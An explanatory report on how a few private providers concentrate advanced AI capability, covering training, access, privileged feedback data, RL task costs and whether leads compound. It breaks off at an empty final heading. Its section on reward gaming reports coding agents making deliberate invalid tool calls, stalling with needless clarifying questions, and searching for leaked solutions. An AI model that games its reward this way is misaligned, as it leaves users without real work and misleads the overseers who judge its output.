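# Concentration of advanced AI capability in private providers, and public-access alternatives

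## How AI agents are built and offered

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's database. It plans and carries out tasks with many steps for someone, such as repairing a faulty program or reconciling a year of accounts. A few private companies build the strongest agents. The company that runs a model or agent, called its provider, decides who may use it and on what terms. Corrigan (2025), in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition*, argues that large technology firms can pick winners in the AI market because they control computing infrastructure, training data, models and distribution channels. The public alternatives under discussion include open interfaces that let outside software connect on equal terms, shared sandboxes for training and testing agents away from real systems, and baseline agents that a public body runs or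 guarantees.

### From raw text to a working agent

Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a convenient model to follow through the stages. Moonshot published the model's weights, a technical report and key parts of the training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).

The first stage is pretraining. A model starts as a very large set of random numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program feeds it text split into tokens, which are short words or parts of words, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. After trillions of these predictions,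 the model has learned grammar, many facts and a good deal of programming.

Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and pretraining at that scale takes thousands of specialised chips and engineers who can keep them working together for weeks. Developers build at this scale because performance improves predictably with more data, parameters and compute (processing power), as Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Public AI*. Firms that already own data centres therefore start ahead, and the white paper traces the present oligopoly to older monopolies in cloud computing and digital platforms. In May 2025, Corrigan listed six highly capitalised American firms building ever-larger models: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Moonshot is a partial exception, because it trained K3 with constrained hardware. The company says its own computing design made training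 250 percent more efficient.

A pretrained model only continues text. Someone who asks it to fix a program may get another question in the same style, because web pages often continue that way. Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions. Developers first fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of examples of the behaviour they want. They then use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

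To post-train an agent, developers need realistic tasks, reliable ways to score them and people who know the work, all of which are slow to assemble. Raw text is of little help. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of 206 professional tasks produced with 14 specialised data suppliers, and a training programme generally needs far more tasks. Developers can also train on data from users. xAI trained its Grok 4.5 model partly on real usage data from the code editor Cursor, according to *AI戰場白熱化* (2026) from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒. Companies that have never pretrained a large model can still do post-training. The coding company Cognition built its SWE-2.1 model by applying reinforcement learning to a Moonshot model whose weights anyone can download, according to *Models & labs* from the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI.

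The third stage adds the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. For a coding agent it works as a loop:

1. The harness sends the model the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, for example to open a file or run a test.
3. The harness checks that the user has permitted the action, carries it out and adds the result to the text that the model will see next.
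4. The loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit on time or money.

A small team can write a harness without a data centre, and many do. How well a model performs depends partly on the quality of this software. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, runs competing models through its own harness on several tests, which keeps differences between harnesses from affecting the scores.

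The hosted service comes last. The provider runs the agent for many users at once, on its own or rented servers, and every step of a task uses compute. The amount of compute used on a task affects how capable the agent is. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the Artificial Analysis index at the lowest effort setting and 58 at the highest, while the average cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. Two customers using the same model may therefore have agents with quite different capabilities.

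*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. A developer can have a strong model and still lack the capacity to serve it. A provider with spare capacity and a large customer base is better placed to do so, and its customers' work also generates records that it may use in the next round of post-training, where its terms allow.

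### Three forms of access

People can access a finished model in three ways. They can use a product built on it, such as a chat application or coding assistant. They can connect their own software to the hosted model through an API (application programming interface), for which the provider charges by the token. Or they can download the model's weights and run it themselves. OpenAI sells its GPT-6.2 models in the first two ways, inside its ChatGPT Work and Codex products and through an API, according to the company's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

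| Form of access | What the user can inspect | What the user can change | What the user keeps if the provider withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished product | Answers, and whatever steps the provider displays | Settings, instructions, connected files | Saved outputs and exported files |
| API | Every request and response, and the user's own harness | Prompts, tools and harness; the model itself only if the provider offers fine-tuning | The harness and logs, but no model |
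| Downloadable weights | The parameters and the model's internal calculations | The model itself, within the licence | A working copy, for as long as the user can run it |

Models with the same API prices can differ widely in cost per task. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, its top public model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has the same list prices. Yet Astra cost about $4 per task on the Artificial Analysis index, while Fable 5.2 cost $26.54, according to the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). Most of the difference probably comes from the number of tokens each model uses per task.

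API customers can alter a model only if the provider allows it. Some providers fine-tune a hosted model on a customer's examples, but the altered version stays on the provider's servers and is unavailable once the service ends. GPT-6.2 launched without a fine-tuning option, 极客公园 reported.

The model an agent runs on may be withdrawn. In June 2026 the US government had Anthropic pull Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch (Pritchard, 2026, *The AI Model the Government Pulled 3 Days After Launch*). Access returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*. A firm that had built on Fable 5 in those three days still had its prompts and harness but had to find another model to use with them.

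Nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded. Amazon (2026), which released the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, reports that customers want to run models on their own hardware or customise them with their own data. The largest models are hard to run, however. At one byte per parameter, K3's weights alone fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a single graphics processor can hold, so a user needs a cluster of processors or a hosting company that has one. In the developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27% of respondents named infrastructure or compute costs as an obstacle to using open models and 24% named maintenance and updates. Open models also reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The right to keep a model is most useful to organisations with the staff and machines to run it, but other users can still move the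 same model from one hosting company to another.

Licences also set limits, which vary between releases. When Moonshot announced K3, it permitted developers to adapt the model for internal research or end-user products.

A model with downloadable weights is an *open-weight* model, whether or not its developer publishes anything else. A *fully open* model also comes with its training data, code and training record. Users can run and modify a model with the weights alone, but outsiders need the rest to check what went into it or rebuild it from scratch. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classes Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and Zhipu's GLM as open-weight only, and Pythia, SmolLM, Marin and the Allen Institute's OLMo as fully open. Nvidia's Nemotron falls in between because much of its training data has been released, but not all. "Open source", applied to AI, usually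 means open weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. Mozilla found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data that the formal definition of open-source AI requires.

### Capability, market share and use

"Concentration" can refer to capability, market share, or use. Capability is concentrated when few organisations can build an agent of a given strength. Market share is how sales divide among sellers, and use is how the work people give to AI divides among models. Evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

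Suppose twenty companies each have 5% of coding-assistant sales, and all of them call the same provider's model through its API. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage shares, which runs from near zero to 10,000 for a monopoly. The index is 20 × 5² = 500 for the assistants, which suggests a competitive market, but 100² = 10,000 for the model they all use. If the provider raised its price or withdrew the model, it would affect all twenty companies at once.

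Developers also depend on the companies that release open-weight models. They have built more than 170,000 models on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on a survey by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. These models inherit Qwen's strengths and faults. The dependence is milder, though, because Alibaba could not switch off existing versions even if it stopped publishing new ones.

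The most capable models are also not always the most used. On September 1, 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis index, as Mozilla noted. In August, however, eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, were open-weight. OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it, so they exclude use of ChatGPT and of models bought directly from a provider. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day in August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. Those two figures are five months apart, during a period of fast growth, and the comparison leaves out OpenAI's own applications.

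A model's share of tokens can differ from its share of revenue. 凤凰网 gives list prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. If the two models produced equal numbers of output tokens at those prices, Fable 5 would collect 50 ÷ 54.4, or about 92%, of the combined revenue from them. Open models can therefore be "winning" by token use while a few companies dominate by revenue.

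### The leading providers in late 2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest public models. According to 极客公园, Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, GPT-6.2 Astra at 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 in mid-November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) still ranked Fable 5.2 first among public models on December 3. The order at the top depends on the test. Kan and colleagues ranked Astra first on their own benchmark of professional work, and when Artificial Analysis relaunched its index in October, six different models led its nine component tests, including one from Moonshot. Highly ranked models may still do inadequate work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

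Raschka found that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads open-weight models overall and Amazon's Ergo leads the American ones. Both trail the public frontier by some months, though the gap varies a great deal with the task. In Amazon's published results, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 on DeepSWE, a public software-engineering test, slightly ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 75.2. On Amazon's internal test of very long tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 72.6 and the best open-weight model, Ergo, scored 20.5. Amazon designed the second test and has an interest in how Ergo compares with other open models, but no obvious reason to favor Anthropic.

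These rankings cover only what the companies have released. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and that many of their employees doubt the companies can release them safely. A company can use such a model internally, including for research on the next one, while outsiders have no access to it through a product, API or weights.

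## How privileged data and feedback make an agent stronger

Some post-training material is *privileged data and feedback*, which a provider has because of its position and rivals cannot readily obtain. For example, a company with millions of users sees where its agent fails at their work, which a rival without users would have to guess or pay people to find out.

### Four kinds of privileged material

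Live user interactions are the best-known kind of privileged data. When a programmer keeps an agent's change, undoes it an hour later or writes back to complain, the provider gets a judgement of the agent's work as a by-product of running the service.

Developers also buy or build environments, the settings in which an agent acts during training. Barber and Denain gathered the views of 18 people at AI labs and environment suppliers for Epoch AI in early 2026. They describe environments such as a code repository with failing tests, a copy of Airbnb's website and a copy of Excel. Each task consists of an instruction and a grader. One copy of Excel may support hundreds of tasks, whereas a coding environment often has only one. If a supplier agrees to provide environments or tasks exclusively to one customer, other developers cannot train on them.

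Companies that make business software know its odd cases better than any AI developer does, and some of them now work with one. Barber and Denain list Benchling, which makes software for biologists, as a partner of Anthropic, and Shopify and Stripe as partners of OpenAI. Barber and Denain do not know the exact details, but they think it likely that partners often help build environments or tasks. *AI数据公司融资升温*, from the Chinese technology outlet 虎嗅网 (2026), reports that Anthropic also sends engineers to work inside client companies. Financial firms are reluctant to open up their operations, but some agree because they fear that a competitor will go first. Engineers on site can see whether the agent's work helped the business, which a simulation built from old records cannot show.

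AI companies also learn from their own staff. Engineers at Cursor, which makes a code editor, use the company's models all day and report their failures, Lee Robinson of Cursor said in a talk written up in AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026). Cursor also builds a private test, CursorBench, from its engineers' coding sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public tests, and has much shorter instructions (Cursor Research Team, *Composer 2 Technical Report*, 2026). Robinson said that Cursor keeps the codebase behind most of these tasks out of training. The sessions therefore help Cursor decide what to train for, even though the model does not learn from them directly.

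The definition is hardest to apply to data that anyone could buy but few can afford. Suppose a supplier offers anyone a set of 10,000 legal tasks for $20 million, which a large developer could afford but a university could not. The set is expensive but not privileged, because the obstacle is money rather than position. The distinction matters for policy because a government grant would let the university buy this set, but not tasks that the supplier has promised to someone else or user records that a provider refuses to sell.

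A sales ban could also make data privileged that developers can now buy. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, argues that the United States should bar its data suppliers from selling to Chinese AI developers. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with American data-labelling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That estimate comes second-hand from two entrepreneurs and covers much more than environments.

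User records are sometimes for sale too. 虎嗅网 reports that in China, a single record of a user's actions can cost 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete work process about 10,000 yuan. When one founder asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, the friend advised the founder to stop making products and sell data instead.

### How reinforcement learning uses a task

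A small coding task shows how such material changes a model:

1. **Task.** The training program puts the model in an environment and gives it an instruction. Here the environment is the code of an online shop from which someone has deleted the function that adds up a shopping basket. The instruction is to restore it.
2. **Attempts.** The model tries the task several times from the same starting point, say eight times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
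3. **Grading.** The grader runs the shop's tests on each attempt and gives 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. Two attempts pass.
4. **Comparison.** The program subtracts the group's average score, 2 ÷ 8 = 0.25, from each attempt's score. The two successes get +0.75 and the six failures get −0.25.
5. **Update.** The program adjusts the model's parameters to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so, in proportion to these numbers.

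In symbols, the update moves the parameters in the direction that increases the sum of (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) × log *pᵢ* over all attempts, where *rᵢ* is the score of attempt *i*, *r̄* is the average score, and *pᵢ* is the combined probability the model gives the attempt's tokens.

If all eight attempts fail, the average is 0 and every difference is 0, so the parameters do not change. The same happens if all eight succeed. In both cases, the developer pays for attempts that do not improve the model.

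More attempts make a hard task usable for training. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 2% success rate, that chance is about 15% with eight attempts, 73% with 64, and 92% with 128. Several people told Barber and Denain that they want tasks with a success rate of at least 2–3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Brendan Foody, chief executive of the data supplier Mercor, looks for tasks that a model fails on one try but gets right once or twice in 16, according to Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*. That is a success rate of roughly 6 to 13%.

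A set of tasks loses value as the model improves. One person suggested to Barber and Denain that a developer might drop a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. Tasks that the model never solves may be worth keeping, since some become solvable later in training, but the developer needs to know that they are possible. It can check this by having another expert solve the task without seeing the answer. A developer therefore needs a steady supply of tasks near the limit of what its current model can do, and a provider that watches its agent at work has a good idea of where that limit is.

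Some versions of the method also divide each difference by the group's standard deviation. The Cursor Research Team left this step out when training Composer 2, Cursor's coding model, because it exaggerates trivial differences between equally correct attempts. Such attempts can score differently because Cursor gives extra rewards for things like coding style. Suppose seven attempts score 1.00 and an eighth scores 0.99 because of a clumsy comment. After the division, the eighth gets −2.65, the same as if it had scored 0, so training would discourage the comment as strongly as broken code.

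Long tasks are also hard to learn from, because an attempt may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens and a single score at the end does not identify the step that went wrong. Robinson described how Cursor partly addresses this by inserting a written hint at the point of a mistake, such as a list of the available tools after a failed tool call. Training then moves the model towards what it would have done with the hint.

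In fields such as law, no automatic test can determine whether an answer is right. Mercor has lawyers write up a matter they once worked on, outline the emails and files that would go with it, and write a rubric, which lists the points a good answer must contain. 虎嗅网 reports that a rubric can have 40 or 50 entries and sometimes more than 100. Foody says people have to write most tasks and rubrics because a model cannot reliably identify its own mistakes. He has an interest in that conclusion because he sells experts' time, but it is plausible wherever an answer is hard to check.

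Training tasks for coding depend less on experts than legal ones do. Robinson described how Cursor generates a working application, deletes a feature so that some tests fail, and rewards the model for making all the tests pass again. Any developer with enough compute can make tasks this way, so rivals should find it easier to match a company's coding tasks than its legal ones.

Mercor's published results suggest that fewer than 2,000 training tasks are enough to improve an agent considerably in a narrow field. Mercor trained Zhipu's open-weight GLM-4.7 on 1,800 professional tasks, and the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%, Foody said. In another run, training on 1,928 tasks raised a Qwen model's first-attempt success rate on 480 separate tasks from 16.11% to 27.29%, according to EconoTimes. As a supplier, Mercor has an incentive to publish its best results, and both models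 still failed more than 70% of the time.

### What tasks and environments cost

Interviewees told Barber and Denain that a task usually costs $200 to $2,000. Especially complex software-engineering tasks can cost $20,000, but this is rare. New environments cost extra, at about $20,000 for a copy of a website and around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. Two founders of environment companies independently said that exclusive deals cost four to five times as much as shared ones. The supplier Mechanize estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on compute for each task they train on.

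One training team told 虎嗅网 that 10,000 to 100,000 good examples can make a model quite strong in a specialised field. The table shows the cost of 10,000 tasks at the early-2026 prices, excluding the cost of any new environments.

| Cost of 10,000 tasks | At $200 per task | At $2,000 per task |
|---|---|---|
| Shared tasks | $2 million | $20 million |
| Exclusive tasks | $8–10 million | $80–100 million |
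| Compute for training | $24 million | $24 million |
| Total with shared tasks | $26 million | $44 million |
| Total with exclusive tasks | $32–34 million | $104–124 million |

These sums assume that $200 to $2,000 is the price of a shared task. If some of the quoted prices were for exclusive deals, the exclusive totals are too high. The compute figure may also be high for a company that adapts an existing open-weight model. Mercor's run on GLM-4.7 used about $500,000 of compute, or roughly $280 per task.

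When tasks are cheap, most of the money goes on compute, so a buyer who saves money by choosing lower-quality tasks can easily waste more than it saves. The data for expensive exclusive tasks costs more than three times as much as the compute. A company would pay that only if it expected to gain from keeping the tasks from competitors, or if it needed tasks made specially for its own model.

In the second half of 2026, Foody gave newer prices of $2,000 per task for legal environments, within a full range of $50 to $10,000. He also said that some frontier labs might buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, such an order would cost $100 million a month. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million, or about $102 million a month from all its customers. Either very few customers place orders of that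 size or most of the tasks in them cost much less than $2,000.

Prices depend heavily on wages. In Foody's example, a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs Mercor $1,500 before margin. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters now advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. At that rate, the same ten hours would cost $4,000. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, 茄子 reports, so it has limited room to cut prices unless tasks take fewer hours to write.

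Smaller developers can save money by buying shared datasets. Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on datasets that it sells to several customers, and Foody said newer labs generally choose these. Mercor also has separate teams that build exclusive datasets for its most important customers.

Large developers also build environments themselves, and one founder told Barber and Denain that these developers had recently begun doing much more of this. Building in-house lets them avoid paying a supplier's margin and keep their training priorities secret. A developer with its own product can turn users' requests into training tasks. A developer's staff are also among the best available experts on some subjects, above all AI research.

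Even the biggest buyers spend far more on compute than on tasks. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. OpenAI's projected spending on research and development compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. The leading developers can therefore afford almost any dataset on the market, while a university or a small company would struggle to pay for the 10,000 tasks in the table.

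### Cursor's live-feedback loop

Even a good simulated environment lacks a real user. Copying a programmer's computer is fairly easy, but predicting how the programmer will react to an agent's work is much harder. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor tries to address this by training on its customers' reactions. The company first used the method on Tab, its code-completion model, and then on Composer, its agent model.

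Software in the editor records how users respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. Jackson and colleagues do not give the full formula, but part of the reward depends on the model's edits. Cursor then updates all the model's weights and runs the new version on a set of tests, including CursorBench. If the new version is not significantly worse at anything, Cursor releases it to users. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day.

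Fast updates keep the feedback relevant, because feedback is most informative about the version of the model that produced the behaviour. After several updates the model behaves differently, and training on old reactions can push it too far in a direction that no longer helps. User reactions are also a noisy measure of quality, so each update needs a large batch of them. A company with only a few thousand users would probably struggle to collect that many in five hours, even with the same software and engineers.

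Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares results from users given different versions. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and the time users waited for a response fell by 10.3%.

These gains are real but small. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the first figure is a relative change or a change in percentage points, but it makes little difference. If 80% of edits had survived before, the new figure would be about 82% either way. They also give no margins of error, but Cursor has so much traffic that chance is unlikely to explain much of the change.

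It is less clear why users were happier. Some of the fall in complaints may be due to faster answers rather than better code. Surviving edits are also an imperfect sign of quality, since programmers may keep code with unnoticed faults. None of the three measures shows whether the agent can now complete harder tasks. Cursor also did not report what the same amount of extra training on simulated tasks would have achieved. A 2% gain would matter more if it accumulated from one cycle to the next, but a single comparison cannot establish whether it does.

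Cursor has made much larger gains with simulated tasks. To build Composer 2, it further pretrained Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 on code, then used reinforcement learning on tasks chosen to resemble its customers' most common requests. The Cursor Research Team reports that Composer 2 scored 61.3 on CursorBench, compared with 36.0 for Kimi K2.5. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of software repairs, Composer 2 scored 73.7. Kimi K2.5 scored 65.1 on that test when Cursor ran it, while Moonshot reported 73.0.

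The improvement was greatest on work that resembles Cursor's own. Knowing what users ask for may well have contributed, but Cursor chose both the training tasks and the test, and it has not separated the effect of that knowledge from the effect of more training on code. On present evidence, watching users may be most valuable for choosing what to simulate, and training directly on their reactions may be a useful refinement.

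Live feedback will probably become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs. Most of Cursor's users now respond within an hour of a suggested edit. A user who leaves an agent to work all afternoon will respond less often, but each response will judge a finished piece of work.

### How models game their rewards

A model *games* its reward when it scores well without doing what the developer wanted. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so the model can learn to game its reward wherever the score differs from the developer's aim. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in which Composer did this.

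Cursor originally discarded any training example in which Composer made an invalid tool call. On tasks it was likely to fail, Composer could therefore make an invalid call to avoid the penalty it would probably get for a real attempt, and it learned to do so on purpose. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the quality of Composer's edits, so Composer could not be penalized for code it had not written. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Sometimes a question is the right response, but the reward never penalized asking too many. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor had not noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward.

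Simulated training has the same problem, usually because the environment contains the answer. Cursor caught agents searching a repository's history for the finished solution and looking online for copies of public tests. It now removes the history before a test begins and limits which websites the agent can reach, Robinson said. Many environments lack such precautions. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports leaks in the repository records of two-thirds of the environments in a set released publicly by the Chinese company Xiaomi. OpenAI stopped using the test SWE-bench Verified after a review of 138 tasks found substantial problems in 59.4% of them, 虎嗅网 reports.

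People in the industry told Barber and Denain that resistance to gaming is the most important quality in an environment, and that the first version of a grader rarely has it. Mercor runs the customer's model on a task ten times and has reviewers and software check that the scores match the quality of the work. Much of the price covers this checking. A competitor that copied the tasks but used careless graders could end up with a worse agent.

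Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes gaming both more likely and easier to catch. A complete commercial product gives a model more ways to cheat than a simulation does, but real users complain when their work is not done, whereas cheating in a simulation only produces a higher score. The argument is persuasive for faults that users can see, such as an agent that keeps asking questions. It is weaker for a security hole that comes to light months later, after the user has kept the code and the model has been rewarded.

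### What providers may train on

A provider may hold many user records that its own terms bar it from using for training. OpenAI and Anthropic both distinguish mainly between individual and business customers. The table summarises OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Anthropic's two pages on personal data, one for consumer products and one for commercial products.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
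|---|---|---|
| Personal plans | May train on ChatGPT conversations and Codex tasks unless the user opts out | May train on chats and coding sessions if the user's settings allow it |
| Personal plans after opting out | May still train on a conversation if the user rates a response in it | May still train on material the user submits as feedback, and on conversations flagged for safety review |
| Business plans and API | No training by default; the customer can choose to share data | No training by default; exceptions for feedback, explicit consent and a partner programme |

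The default setting for data sharing matters because many people never change it. OpenAI turns sharing on by default for ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, according to its *What if I want to keep my history on*. Opting out applies only to new conversations. Codex, the company's coding agent, has a separate setting for training on a user's full coding environment, and opting out in ChatGPT does not change it.

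Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would train on conversations unless users opted out (Wheeler, 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It also began keeping data for five years if users allow training, compared with 30 days if they do not, although it promises not to use deleted conversations in future training. The longer retention period lets the company use today's conversations to train models several generations from now.

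Users who have opted out of training could easily miss that feedback is an exception. Clicking a thumbs-up button may give OpenAI the entire conversation, including any documents pasted into it.

Under these rules, whether a user's work can be used for training depends more on the plan than on the kind of work. A freelance programmer who uses Claude Code on a personal plan may be contributing to Anthropic's next model, while a bank that uses the same agent under a business contract is not, unless it agrees to. By default, both companies exclude much of the professional work that would be most useful for training agents. This may be one reason developers pay lawyers and bankers to recreate their work in simulated offices.

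Business customers have some reason to share data and feedback with AI providers. OpenAI invites API customers to contribute feedback, test results and fine-tuning data, and presents this as a way to get models that better suit their needs. A firm that accepts may get a better agent for its own work, but its competitors will get the same agent unless the improvement stays in a private version of the model.

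## Whether the leading providers' advantage lasts

A provider with many users collects feedback that its rivals cannot get, and Cursor's results suggest that such feedback improves an agent somewhat. Whether the leading companies stay ahead depends on how large those gains are and on what rivals can achieve without that feedback.

In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) compare AI with older digital platforms. Many platform markets had years of fierce competition and then tipped, meaning that one or a few companies took most of the market and began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra discuss four forces behind tipping: economies of scale and scope, network effects, data feedback loops and users' reluctance to switch.

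Economies of scale are as strong in AI as they were for platforms, because a model costs a lot to train and little to run for each additional customer. Network effects are much weaker, since a ChatGPT user gains almost nothing when somebody else signs up. Both kinds of business can use customer data to improve their products, but Korinek and Vipra do not regard user data as the main source of better models. The market they described in November 2024 was also highly competitive. Sixteen developers had models that outperformed the original GPT-4, which had been well ahead of its rivals a little over a year earlier, and many observers thought prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

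### The compounding argument

The case for a growing lead has four premises:

1. When people use an agent, its provider gets feedback that rivals lack.
2. The provider can use this feedback to make the agent materially better.
3. A better agent attracts more users.
4. Rivals have no adequate substitute for the feedback.

If all four are true, a small lead brings extra users, their feedback enlarges the lead, and the larger lead brings still more users.

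The first premise is mostly right, although the advantage is smaller than one would expect from user numbers. Business contracts keep much of the most useful work out of training by default. A newcomer can also win users before it has a model of its own. Cursor sold access to other companies' models long before it trained one, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. Developers of open-weight models are in the weakest position to learn from users, since Moonshot, for example, learns nothing from a bank's work when the bank runs Moonshot's Kimi model on its own servers.

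The usual objection to the second premise is diminishing returns. Korinek and Vipra note that the economist Joshua Gans has shown that feedback can even favour the company that is behind, if the value of extra data falls quickly enough. Suppose an agent's quality rises with the logarithm of the number of useful records, and the leader has 100 million records while a rival has 10 million. Another 10 million records would add log₁₀(110 ÷ 100) = 0.04 to the leader's quality and log₁₀(20 ÷ 10) = 0.30 to the rival's. But the leader also has ten times as many users, so it probably collects ten times as many new records. If both companies double their records, each gains 0.30 and the gap stays the same. On these assumptions, the gap grows only if the leader's share of users keeps rising.

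Defenders of the premise can reply that agents keep moving into new kinds of work, where everyone starts with few records and each one is valuable. This is plausible, but there is little published evidence for it. Cursor's live training produced gains of a few percent in a single comparison.

On the third premise, users do move to better agents, but they care about experience and price as well as test scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in tests by Cloutier and colleagues, yet Opus 4.5 gave users a better experience, partly because Anthropic had worked harder on its harness. At its release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8 in a ranking based on users' votes and cost 40% less, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026).

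Market shares also count against a simple version of the argument, that use reliably produces the best agents. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, which used OpenAI's models, together had 69% of spending on generative AI, in figures that Korinek and Vipra cite. Anthropic was so small that the figures grouped it under "others". If the argument were right, OpenAI should have been very hard to beat, but by 2025 Anthropic had made the default agent for programming.

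A provider's lead could still compound within one field, even if it doesn't spread to others. A developer may learn little about repairing software from millions of casual conversations, but it learns a lot from the users of a coding agent. Habit can also keep users with a provider after its agent stops being the best, so its lead in users may outlast the lead in capability that created it.

### A simple model of the gap

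A short equation makes it easier to see how the premises interact. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured its parameters. Let *G* be the gap in quality between the leader and its rivals. The leader wins *b* extra users for each unit of gap, so it has *bG* extra users in total. Each unit of extra use improves its agent by *a* per month, which widens the gap by *abG*. Meanwhile rivals copy, buy or rediscover what the leader has done and close a fraction *d* of the gap each month. The gap therefore changes at the rate

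(*ab* − *d*)*G*

and after *t* months it equals *G*₀ × e^((*ab* − *d*)*t*), where *G*₀ is the gap at the start. It grows if *ab* is larger than *d* and shrinks if *ab* is smaller. The table works through one case of each, starting from a gap of 8 points on some index of capability.

| | Shrinking gap | Growing gap |
|---|---|---|
| Extra users per point of gap (*b*) | 2 million | 2 million |
| Points gained per month from each million extra users (*a*) | 0.01 | 0.03 |
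| Feedback effect (*ab*) | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Rate of catching up (*d*) | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Net monthly rate (*ab* − *d*) | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Gap after 12 months | 3.1 points | 12.9 points |

Even if better feedback tripled *a* in the first case, the gap would still shrink. With *d* still at 0.10, the net rate would be 0.06 − 0.10 = −0.04, so the gap would shrink more slowly. The result depends at least as much on how fast rivals can catch up as on what the leader learns from its users.

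The equation leaves out improvements that don't come from extra users, such as a larger training run or a new method. If these add *s* points a month to the leader's advantage, and *d* is larger than *ab*, the gap settles at *s* ÷ (*d* − *ab*). With the numbers from the first case and *s* = 0.64, it settles at 0.64 ÷ 0.08 = 8 points. A lead can therefore last for years without compounding, so a steady lag between the leaders and everyone else is not evidence for the compounding argument, although it may matter just as much to people who want the best agent.

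### Distillation and other substitutes

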